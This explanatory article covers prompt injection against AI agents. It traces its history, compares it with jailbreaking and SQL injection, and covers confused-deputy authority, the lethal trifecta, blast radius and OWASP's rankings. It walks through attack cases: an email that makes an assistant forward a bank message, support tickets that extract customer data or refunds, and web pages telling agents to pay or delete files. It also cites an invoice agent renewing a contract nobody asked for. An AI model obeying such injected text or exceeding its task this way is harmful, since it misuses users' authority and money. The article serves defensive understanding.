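# Prompt Injection in AI Agents: The Threat and How Practitioners Are Trained to Handle It

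## What prompt injection is and how it differs from jailbreaking and SQL injection

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that the model will receive as material to work on, such as an email, a web page or a CV. The model then follows that text as an instruction, which neither the software's operator nor its user intended. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the model will read it, and doesn't need a password or a bug in the code.

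A language model is a program that continues text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The text it can use at each step is its context window. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can take into account only what is in this window, which includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier output.

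On its own, a language model only produces text. Developers let it act by connecting it to tools, which are functions the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to send an email, query a database, or run code. An agent is a language model that works in steps towards a goal and can call tools that change things outside the conversation. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that an agent keeps state from one turn to the next, whereas a bare model takes one input and produces one output.

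### An inbox, step by step

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages. The assistant has two tools, one that reads the inbox and one that sends mail. Four of the five messages are ordinary. The fifth is from a stranger and looks like a routine note about an invoice, but in the last paragraph the sender asks whatever assistant is processing the mailbox to forward the latest message from the bank to an outside address.

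| Step | What happens | What this adds to the context window | Who wrote the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The session starts | System prompt, descriptions of the two tools | Operator |
| 2 | The worker asks for a summary | The request | User |
| 3 | The model calls the inbox tool | The call | Model |
| 4 | The tool returns the mail | Five emails, with the stranger's paragraph among them | Five senders |
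| 5 | The model calls the sending tool | A call containing the bank's message and the outside address | Model |
| 6 | The tool sends the mail | A confirmation | Mail software |
| 7 | The model answers the worker | A summary of the morning's mail | Model |

Every component worked as designed. The inbox tool returned the inbox, the sending tool sent what the model passed to it, and the worker may well get an accurate summary and notice nothing. The failure occurs between steps 4 and 5, when the context window holds a request from the worker and another from the stranger, and the model acts on both. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority in this way.

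An ordinary program would have kept commands and content apart because it has separate input channels for them. An agent manages all its inputs in a single context, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*. Developers generally trust the system prompt and the user's request and distrust what the tools return, but all of it ends up in one sequence of text, separated only by textual markers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking largely from how a passage sounds, even when the markers around it indicate a different speaker.

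### Definition and early history

*SoK* (2026), a paper that aims to map the range of these attacks, gives the usual definition in formal terms. The context is C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is a set of data segments: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, replies from other agents and stored memories. The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d strictly as content. An attacker inserts some text x into this context, written so that the model will treat it as an authoritative instruction. The attack succeeds when the model's response meets the attacker's objective and violates the operator's policy. Because models generate text with some randomness, the same x may fail on one run and work on the next, so the attacker looks for the x most likely to succeed.

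The form of the attack depends on where x is. In direct injection, x is in u because the person using the model types it there. In indirect injection, x is in d, in content that the model reads while working for someone other than the attacker, as happened in the inbox. Some attacks fall between the two, such as when an attacker hides text in a passage on a website and a visitor pastes the passage into a chatbot. This is direct injection by position, but the person who pasted the text is the victim.

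The direct form came first. On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a passage but instead followed an instruction in it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the trick. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) was worried less about the model than about the products built on it, because developers normally appended a customer's text to a fixed prompt. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot built this way, and strangers were soon making it post whatever they liked.

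Willison may not have been the first to notice the weakness. McHugh (2026) reports in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* that Preamble, the security company where McHugh works, had already found it and called it "command injection", and that Willison coined the term "prompt injection" independently.

In all these cases the attacker was the user. In February 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues) considered attacks by other people and introduced the term indirect prompt injection. The paper showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human reader, could steer the chat assistant in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser. It compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. It also foresaw attacks on personal assistants that read email, have access to private data and send messages, which is almost exactly the inbox example.

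### Jailbreaking

Many people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a chatbot to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. Willison (2024) complained of repeatedly seeing the two confused and distinguished them by their targets. Prompt injection attacks an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, while jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model. He argues that if no one has joined trusted and untrusted text, there is no prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he later blamed the confusion partly on the name, which people take to mean "injecting prompts" into a model.

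Official bodies, unlike Willison, have classed jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), whose ranked lists of vulnerabilities many developers use, does so in its 2025 list. The US standards agency NIST put jailbreaking under direct injection in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, a choice Willison called a misclassification in January 2024.

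*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines these attacks by whose rules the text breaks. In its example of direct injection, a customer persuades a service agent to explain the company's pricing algorithm, which the company has told the agent not to do. The explanation is harmless in itself, and an internal auditor could properly ask for it. In its example of a jailbreak, a researcher asks an agent for instructions to make a biological weapon, which the model should refuse to give anyone. In indirect injection, a third party's text makes the agent do something that does not serve the user's task.

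| | Who writes the text | Whose rules it breaks | Who usually bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection | A third party | The user's, and often the operator's | The user |
| Direct injection | The user | The operator's | The operator |
| Jailbreak | The user, as a rule | The model developer's safety rules | People outside the conversation, if anyone |

OWASP's grouping is reasonable for chatbots but misleading for agents. Someone who tests a chatbot by typing at it will try much the same tricks for both purposes, and an operator's rule can be hard to tell from a developer's rule from outside. But an agent can do harm through ordinary tasks such as forwarding an email, which no safety training teaches a model to refuse. A model could turn down every request for a weapon and still send the bank's message to the stranger. Siu and colleagues likewise note that an agent secure against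 jailbreaks may still be vulnerable to direct injection.

One piece of text can also be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak. McHugh breaks an injection into seven components. One of them, privilege escalation, can mean bypassing the model's refusals or abusing powers the agent already holds, and an analyst should record the two types separately. In the inbox email, the carrier is the invoice note, the harmless-looking content that gets the text in front of the model. The delivery vector is indirect, by email. There is no concealment unless the sender has hidden the paragraph from human readers. The context-break is whatever makes the model treat the material as finished and what follows as a new instruction. The escalation is abuse of existing powers, with no refusal to overcome. The payload is the request to forward the message, and the return channel is the outgoing mail. A typical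 chatbot jailbreak would instead bypass the model's refusals, and its return channel would be the chat window.

### SQL injection

Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up visitors by name, and its code builds each command by joining fixed SQL to whatever the visitor typed into a form. If a visitor types a quotation mark followed by their own command, the quotation mark can end the name early, and the database will run the rest as code, even though the programmer thought of it as data.

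Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection without having to recognise an attack. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder, as in `select * from users where username = ?`, and passes the visitor's text separately. The database treats that text only as a value, so even if it contains quotation marks, SQL keywords or a complete command, the database looks for a user with that name.

In 2022, Willison hoped for the same thing in language models, a way to pass instructions and data as separate parameters. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted an "instruction" and an "input" separately. That model still obeyed commands placed in the input. The separation existed in the programmer's code but did not give the model a reliable way to treat the input only as data. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022)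 that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, he thought parameterised prompts would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on the models of the day.

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) rejected the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, explains that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so engineers can enforce the separation. A language model only predicts the next token. A recruiter's system may label one passage as the task of scoring a CV and another as the CV, but the model predicts its continuation from all of the text together, so a hidden line in the CV can affect that prediction as the task description does. Developers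 can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data for it, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. David C worries that developers who know SQL injection will wait for a fix to the root cause, which may never come. He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and limiting the damage.

This is a judgement about how present models work, and David C words it as one ("may never be totally mitigated"). It doesn't prove that nobody could build a model with a real boundary between instructions and data. But in 2022 a parameter slot looked like a feature that OpenAI could simply add, and now the burden of proof is on those who think such a boundary can be built. McHugh uses the SQL injection analogy to analyse attacks but not to guide defence, which seems right.

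### Where the definition strains

The SQL comparison also suggests that data and instructions are two kinds of text, and that an attack is an instruction in the data. Several papers from 2026 test this idea on cases where it gives the wrong answer.

Users sometimes want an agent to follow instructions it finds in a document, such as a recipe on a website. Siu and colleagues object that under earlier definitions, the recipe's oven temperature and an order to send away all the user's data could both count as injections, since both are commands from outside. Their definition requires both that the instruction come from an unauthenticated source and that the resulting action not serve the user's task. The oven temperature meets only the first condition. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a document contains a sentence asking the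 reader to send the finished report to a certain address. If the user wanted a summary, the sentence is material to report on, and an agent that obeys it has fallen for an injection. If the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the sentence is a legitimate command. The paper, written mostly by Microsoft researchers, describes attacks along nine dimensions. Three of these (whether the injection is on the user's topic, what it is meant to change, and whether it leaves the user's task intact) cannot be determined from the injected text without knowing what the user asked for.

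The two-part test runs into difficulty when the injected request is close to the user's task. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains a line telling the agent to pay with a particular card. They call this a security violation because only the user may choose the card, but they also state that the payment serves the shopping task. Their formula treats an instruction from an unauthenticated source as harmless if the action serves the task, so it would classify this action as secure. Judging the choice of card separately from the act of paying could rescue the formula, but the result would then depend entirely on who may choose the card.

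*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Amazon researchers, defines outside content as an indirect injection when it tries to influence a decision that its source has no authority to settle, whatever its wording. In one example, an agent is resolving a dispute over a damaged item. The user has named the platform's order record as the basis for the refund, and the record authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. The buyer could demand that sum, invent a policy that adds repair costs, or state that the authorised total is higher. Only the demand reads like an instruction, but all three are aimed at the same wrong payment.

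This definition gives the clearest answer for a web page that praises its own product. A manufacturer who writes that its vacuum cleaner is the best on the market is advertising, and a human shopper would have to discount the claim too. If the user asked what the manufacturer claims, the page is the proper source, and a false claim on it is misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect. If the page tells AI assistants to rank the product first, that is an injection under any of these definitions. The definitions disagree about cases between these. For example, the user might ask which cleaner won a particular consumer test and point the agent to the published results, while the manufacturer's page falsely says its cleaner won. The authority test counts that false claim as an injection, but a definition that requires an instruction does not.

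The wider definition counts a good deal of ordinary lying as prompt injection. Two sets of results suggest that this drawback is worth accepting, at least for people who test agents. Zhang and colleagues tried a defence that detects injected text and removes it. With the defence in place, attacks that stated the attacker's objective outright succeeded 2.4% of the time, and attacks that asserted a false state of affairs succeeded 12.1% of the time. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared injections that abandon the user's task with ones that stay near it, such as an instruction to move a workshop from 10 to 11 a.m. in an otherwise correct announcement. The study tested seven models and counted a sample as a success for the attacker if at least one of three runs worked. On language tasks, the near-task injections aimed at a wrong answer had a higher success rate on every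 model, by between 9.3 and 35.8 percentage points. The program that wrote these attacks had seen the user's request and a correct answer, which is more than most real attackers would know, so the gap may be a different size in real attacks. Evidently, an agent that is good at rejecting instructions that look out of place can be much worse at rejecting those that fit in.

An agent can easily tell which source has authority when the user has named it, but users seldom do. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the email if the approval is real, but the same words are an attack if the sender made it up. They argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some honest requests. This argument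 assumes that the agent cannot check the claim. An agent with access to a record of approvals could. Zhang and colleagues make their cases decidable in this way, by having each one name a source, visible to the agent, that settles the question. Even so, when two annotators separately checked 111 draft cases for whether the user's request settled the decision and the attack contradicted it, they agreed on only 84.7%.

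## Why prompt injection matters most when a model can act

Suppose the office worker pastes the five emails into a chatbot that has no tools, instead of using an email assistant. The model still reads the stranger's paragraph and may obey it. It might leave something out of the summary, repeat a false statement about the invoice, or write a message addressed to the stranger. But the bank's message goes nowhere unless the worker sends it. If the email assistant makes the same mistake, the assistant has already sent the message. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, describes this as the difference between incorrect text and incorrect actions.

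Incorrect text can still do some harm. In January 2024, customers of the delivery firm DPD found that its customer-service bot would swear if they told it to, and DPD turned it off. In a passage Willison quotes, *The Economist* called this annoying rather than costly. Some chatbots can also leak private data. If the chat window loads images from web addresses that the model writes, the model can send data out by putting it in an address. The severity of an attack depends on whether the model's output causes anything to happen outside the conversation, whatever the product is called.

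The damage an injection can do depends heavily on the agent's permissions. In its brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, compares the effect of the same injection on two agents. The damage is limited if the agent is tightly sandboxed and has few permissions. If the agent can reach the file system and stored credentials, the injection could lead to stolen data or unauthorised changes.

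### The argument and the first objections

The case for treating prompt injection as central to agent security has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful agents read content that strangers can write.
2. Models do not reliably separate instructions from data.
3. Agents act with the authority of a user or an organisation.
4. So whoever writes the content can sometimes borrow that authority.

The conclusion applies only to an agent that meets all three premises, so a developer can avoid it by making any one of them false.

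Some agents read only trusted sources. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an internal coding agent whose developers filter everything it reads by who wrote it. If the filter works, outsiders can't get their text to the agent. But an agent that answers support tickets or screens CVs can't work this way, because its job is to read text from strangers. Untrusted text can also sit in a trusted system, where it is easy to overlook. A company owns its customer database, but customers typed much of what is in it. In an attack on Salesforce's agent that Willison recorded in September 2025, researchers got their text into a company's sales records through a web form.

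The best-supported objection is that newer models resist injection far more often. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in its coding agent when an automated check also reviewed each action. But the testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, and a real attacker can tailor attacks to the defence in use. Less than three weeks later, Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) relayed a report from the researcher Johann Rehberger of an attack that worked most of the time.

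Attackers can also keep trying. If an attack fails 999 times in 1,000, and each try is independent, someone who sends it 1,000 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. Many businesses also won't pay for the most resistant model to handle routine traffic. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) tested 27 models and found that cheaper models attempted the attacker's action about three times as often as flagship models.

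Models still confuse data with instructions, though the best ones now do so rarely. How much these failures matter depends on how many attempts an attacker gets and what one success is worth.

### Borrowed authority

Programs were misusing other people's authority long before language models existed. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. It belonged to Tymshare, which sold time on its computers. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the engineers had given it permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing information was lost.

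Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources. It was supposed to use its own authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy's solution was to use capabilities, which both identify a file and authorise a program to write to it. A user who had no right to the billing file would have had no capability for it to give to the compiler.

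Like the compiler, an agent combines authority from different sources, but its model may also mistake whose request it is carrying out. The compiler's code kept the user's file name separate from its own, so the engineers could attach the right authority to each. If a model decides which authority to use, the text that misled it about the request can also mislead it about the authority. For this reason, David C thinks engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy but not a language model.

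Siu and colleagues reserve the term "confused deputy" for cases like Hardy's, in which the user lacks the permission. In their example, an employee without access to the HR database asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them because it does have access. David C also uses the term for indirect injection. The distinction matters because running the agent with the employee's own permissions would protect the salaries but not the inbox, since the office worker is entitled to read the bank's message and forward it.

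*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." It lists credential theft, in which the attacker takes a credential and uses it elsewhere, as a separate threat. In a confused deputy attack, the agent keeps the credential and passes a check on whether it may read or send mail. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise treats indirect injection as a way around authorisation, in which the attacker initiates an action and the agent carries it out with the user's authority. The severity of the attack therefore depends on how much authority the agent has at that moment.

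Developers can reduce the risk by limiting an agent's authority, but the task itself requires some authority, and the attacker may want exactly that. For example, an agent that handles refunds has to be able to issue them. Mellafe Zuvic examined three toolkits for building agents (LangChain, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit) and found that all of them let a developer choose which tools the agent has, but by default none checked whether a particular call was allowed, given its amount or destination.

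In a demonstration with mock payments, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a pre-written output in place of one from a deceived model. It contained an instruction to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, which LangChain carried out. The account number had the right format, and nothing checked who owned it. A list of approved actions can even help an attacker. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, told a conference that some attacks used commands already on the list (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

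A person could instead approve each action, so a deceived model could only make proposals. This works if the person reads them. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Among those who had already seen 50 or more requests, about 5% refused. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was arguing for its automated check. But its figures also show that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so people may be better at judging a few large decisions than many small ones.

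Approval can also come too late. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A reviewer who must approve each reply can stop a bad one, but by then the agent has read the sensitive records, and the data may leak through another route that needs no approval.

### A support agent and the lethal trifecta

In June 2025, Willison gave the name "lethal trifecta" to three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Many useful agents have all three, and each step in the theft can look legitimate. Chu makes the general point that agents can cause harm through a combination of actions that are each authorised.

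An AI support agent at an online shop might read tickets, which anyone can submit, look up customer records, and send email. An attacker could submit a ticket about a late parcel that also asks the agent to look up other customers and email their details to an outside address. If the model follows these instructions, the shop has leaked its customers' data. The table shows what remains when the shop removes one ability and keeps the other two.

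| Ability removed | Can an attacker still steal customer data? | What else can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes, with a ticket | All the harms below |
| Reading tickets | Possibly, through text that customers typed into their own records | The agent emails the wrong customer by mistake |
| Seeing customer records | Only what is in the tickets | The agent sends fraudulent messages from the shop's address |
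| Sending email | Only if the agent has another way to send data out | The agent gives staff a false account of a ticket |

Removing the agent's access to the tickets closes the attacker's easiest way in, but it also makes the agent much less useful for support, because staff would have to read the tickets themselves and tell it what to do.

Removing the records only partly protects customers, because the tickets themselves contain names, addresses and order numbers. If the agent handles several tickets in one session, an attacker could use one to extract details from the others. Even without any private data, an attacker could have the agent write to people in the shop's name and ask them for money, from an address that customers trust.

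Meta's rule would allow this agent to run unsupervised. Under the rule, until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent needs supervision by a person or another reliable check if it has all three of these properties in a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state (alter something outside the conversation) or communicate externally. Meta claims that without access to anything sensitive, an injection has "no meaningful impact". Willison, writing as simonw (2025), disagreed, pointing out that untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state can cause harm by themselves. Meta could reply that the shop's email account is itself a sensitive system. The rule would then require supervision for this agent, but a developer would have to work out the possible harms before applying it, and much of its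 appeal is its simplicity.

Removing email is often the most practical choice. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove. But the shop has to find every way the agent can send data out, including web requests, images and links. Even then, an attacker's ticket could make the agent falsely tell staff that a customer is owed a refund, and they might pay it.

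Now suppose the shop removes email and every other way of sending data out, then adds one tool that issues refunds and another that deletes accounts. The agent no longer has the lethal trifecta, so an attacker can't use a ticket to make it send them customer data. But the attacker could still use a ticket to get a refund for an order they received and kept, or to have another customer's account deleted. The trifecta does not cover unauthorised payments or deleted files. It would also not have flagged Hardy's compiler, because Tymshare's billing information was lost without being stolen.

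Willison accepted this in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), writing that the trifecta covers only data theft and omits "even nastier" risks. He also praised Meta for including changes of state. Fogel warned that researchers had shown attacks working with only two of the properties present. A developer can therefore use the trifecta to decide whether an agent is open to data theft, but a missing property doesn't make the agent safe in other respects.

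### Blast radius

For the other harms, it helps to consider the agent's blast radius, which is the most damage it could do with its permissions if it were fully deceived. David C recommends assuming that an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow.

OpenAI's guide separates this into three parts. The reachable surface is everything the agent can access or do, and everywhere it can send information. The effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. The maximum completed effect is the most serious thing the agent can finish before another person or system must make an independent decision.

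Suppose the shop has 50,000 customers. If the agent's login opens every record and its email tool can write to anyone, one deceived agent could leak all 50,000 records. If the login opens only the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, and the email tool replies only to that customer, attackers who have accounts can obtain only their own details. This is close to a rule that David C takes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model processing someone's text has only that person's privileges. The rule suits a support agent quite well because customers mostly ask about their own orders. It would make the email assistant much less useful, because the assistant would lose access to the worker's mail whenever it read a message from a stranger.

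Limits on single actions can also make the possible loss look smaller than it is. If the shop lets the agent issue refunds of up to £50 without approval, an attacker who submits 1,000 successful tickets can take £50,000, unless the shop also limits the number of refunds or their combined value.

Attacks on a model can become less likely to work while the loss from a successful one grows. Suppose a new model follows a tenth as many injected instructions as the old one, and its reassured owner gives it access to ten times as much money. The expected loss is the same as before. Better models therefore reduce the risk less than they seem to if people respond by giving them more to do.

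### Excessive agency

Some of an agent's blast radius is unavoidable given its job, and some is unnecessary. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* covers the unnecessary part, which it attributes to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. A document reader has excessive functionality if it can also delete documents. It has excessive permissions if it logs in with an account that has access to every user's files when it needs only one user's. An agent has excessive autonomy if it can take high-impact actions without anyone checking them. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that excessive agency rose from sixth to third in OWASP's 2026 list, and describes it as a matter of what the model "has been handed".

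Prompt injection is one way to trigger the harm, but an agent with too much permission can also do damage without an attacker. In an example from OpenAI's guide, an invoice agent detects that a document-signing software subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep invoice processing running. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. The agent has misjudged its task, and its payment permissions are broad enough that the mistake could commit the company to the contract.

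Injection can succeed even against an agent that has only the permissions it needs. A support agent needs to send email to answer customers, and an attacker can misuse that ability. Removing unnecessary permissions reduces the damage but does not make the model harder to deceive.

The two problems are worst together, as they were in the inbox. The worker had asked only for a summary, which requires reading mail, but the assistant could also send it. OWASP describes almost the same case and gives three ways to prevent the theft. The developer could choose a mail tool that can only read, log in to the mail service with read-only access, or have the user press "send" on every message. With either read-only option, the stranger's paragraph could still distort the summary, but the assistant couldn't forward the bank's message.

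If the worker had asked the assistant to answer the emails, it would have needed permission to send them, and OWASP's read-only options would have made the task impossible. Because different requests need different permissions, a developer who sets them once, for everything the assistant might do, will give it more than most requests need. The Frontier Model Forum suggests granting a permission only when a task requires it and revoking it straight afterwards. It also acknowledges that this is inconvenient for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day from the inbox, where people want an agent so that they don't have to keep giving it permission.

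## What the record of real attacks shows

In August 2026, OWASP published the third edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranked prompt injection first, as both earlier editions had. For the first time, OWASP also compared practitioners' opinions with records of real incidents. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten based on those records alone.

According to ReversingLabs, which sells software security products, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It built classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to sort the incidents, and 6,639 had enough detail to use. Hundreds of practitioners also voted on which risks matter most. The vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP did not want a single noisy year of data to outweigh the practitioners'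 judgement.

Prompt injection stayed first, which is a little surprising even with these weights. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes sensitive information disclosure, in second place, as the one entry on which the vote and the incidents fully agree. If disclosure came second in both, its weighted average rank would be 2, while prompt injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, would average at least 3.5. So either OWASP weighted scores instead of ranks and prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin, or OWASP made some further allowance for it. Either way, prompt injection ranks first because of practitioners' judgement rather than recorded harm.

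### OWASP's explanation and its rivals

OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes it as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". If that is right, the high rank and the low count are compatible, because the rank also reflects the harm that today's defences keep out of the count.

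The low count of prompt injection incidents can't itself be evidence that defenses work, because it would be just as low if hardly anyone attacked. Invicti, which sells application security tools, writes that low incident counts "mean the defenses are working". But companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, and those still rank high in the incident data. A vulnerability database lists flaws whether or not a criminal ever used them, so one might expect the many researchers looking for prompt injection to add entries.

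Defences stop attacks in tests such as Anthropic's, but to show that defences explain the gap, OWASP would need to know how many real attempts they stop. Other explanations are possible, and several could be true at once.

| Explanation | What we should then find | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | Agents block many serious attempts, and poorly defended agents suffer more harm | Attempts and successes per agent, grouped by the defences in place |
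| Under-reporting | Many attacks never reach a public database | Investigators' case files, insurance claims, mandatory reports |
| Misclassification | Injection caused many incidents that databases list under other headings | A second reading of the same incidents that records cause and harm separately |
| Low attacker interest | Even poorly defended agents meet few serious attempts | Logs from decoy agents that appear to hold something valuable |
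| Overestimation | Poorly defended agents meet serious attempts but seldom lose much | Losses among a known number of deployed agents |

Some attacks probably go unrecorded, because victims like the office worker may have nothing to report. Vulnerability databases also mainly cover widely used software, so an attack on an agent that a company built for itself would usually not appear in them.

Overestimation is harder to test because many of the people who know the subject best also earn a living from it. OWASP's new sponsors, announced in September 2026, include WitnessAI and Evoke Security, which sell security for AI systems. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, works for the security company Exabeam. This doesn't show that commercial interest affected the vote. The same people had as much reason to vote for excessive agency, and their votes on that risk largely matched the incidents. OWASP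 could check for bias by comparing the votes of people who sell defences with everyone else's.

Misinformation has the opposite gap, and it is the widest on the list. Practitioners ranked it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top in the incident data, and it moved from ninth to seventh. OWASP defines it as false or misleading output that seems credible enough to influence a decision or an action. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

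This contrast is probably partly because misinformation is easier to notice. Models make mistakes in ordinary use, without an attacker, and the person who relied on a false answer often finds out, whereas a successful injection may leave no visible sign. A count of incidents also ignores severity, so three wasted hours and an emptied account are weighted equally. The high count for misinformation is a good reason to take it more seriously, but it is weak evidence of whether practitioners overrate prompt injection.

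### Injections on the public web

Attempts are easiest to count on the public web, because anyone can download a large part of it. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up roughly half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The researchers added 3,346 results from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan machines connected to the internet. Many of the 31,206 matches were harmless, such as tutorials about prompt injection. Using rules and manual review, the researchers confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl sample, about eight pages in every million contained an injection.

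The table shows what the injections were for. Some had more than one purpose, so the counts overlap.

| Purpose of the text | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop an AI system from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI, for example by having it include a telltale word | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions, with no clear further aim | 2,632 |
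| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the system prompt | 13 |

About 80% of the injections were in content the site's operator had published. The most common targets were crawlers, programs that collect web pages automatically. A site owner who tells crawlers to output random numbers is interfering with someone's software, but isn't stealing anything. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections resemble the theft from the inbox.

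Khodayari and colleagues tested whether such text works by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of the injections, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the page arrived as plain text, without the markup that could reveal hidden passages, and 8% for the smallest models. It was 0.2% when the models received the raw response from the web server, but about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, largely because the input was too long. In six runs, a model recognised the injection and followed it anyway. Because the models had only been asked for a summary, a successful injection spoiled the summary but caused no loss.

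Khodayari and colleagues consider their total a lower bound, since their list of phrases could miss disguised or non-English text. They report that 99% of the injections were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but their search was more likely to find such injections because many of the phrases on the list are instructions to replace the task. An injection that stays close to the user's task, which Gong and colleagues found more effective, might contain none of those phrases.

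Google, which sells both AI agents and security services, did a similar search of several monthly Common Crawl snapshots, each with two to three billion pages. Its team searched for known phrases, used the Gemini model to assess whether the suspicious text belonged in the document, and had people check the results. In April 2026 it reported finding many pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, and attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and some contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer. Most of these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

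Google also found that detections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It published no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands. Snapshots also vary in size, so if Google did not adjust for this, part of the increase could come from scanning more pages.

Both searches suggest that few attackers are making serious use of the public web. Google found no significant number of advanced attacks, even though researchers had published working methods in 2025. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and that may still be true of the best attackers. Neither search covered email or private documents, where the pattern could be quite different.

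### Pages that ask agents for money

A few injections clearly target agents that can make payments. Three companies published examples in 2026, and all three sell products that they say protect against these attacks.

*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes web pages containing instructions for an agent to buy running shoes, make a donation, or send $5,000 through PayPal. It also describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The attacker had put 24 separate injection attempts in the page to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the ad. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack had worked against an ad-checking system in use.

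Unit 42 concludes that attackers are "actively" using indirect injection. It grades severity by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which techniques succeed. A hidden comment telling any AI that reads it to delete its database is therefore rated "critical", even if no agent obeys. The grades help defenders decide what to guard against, but they do not measure how much harm the attacks caused.

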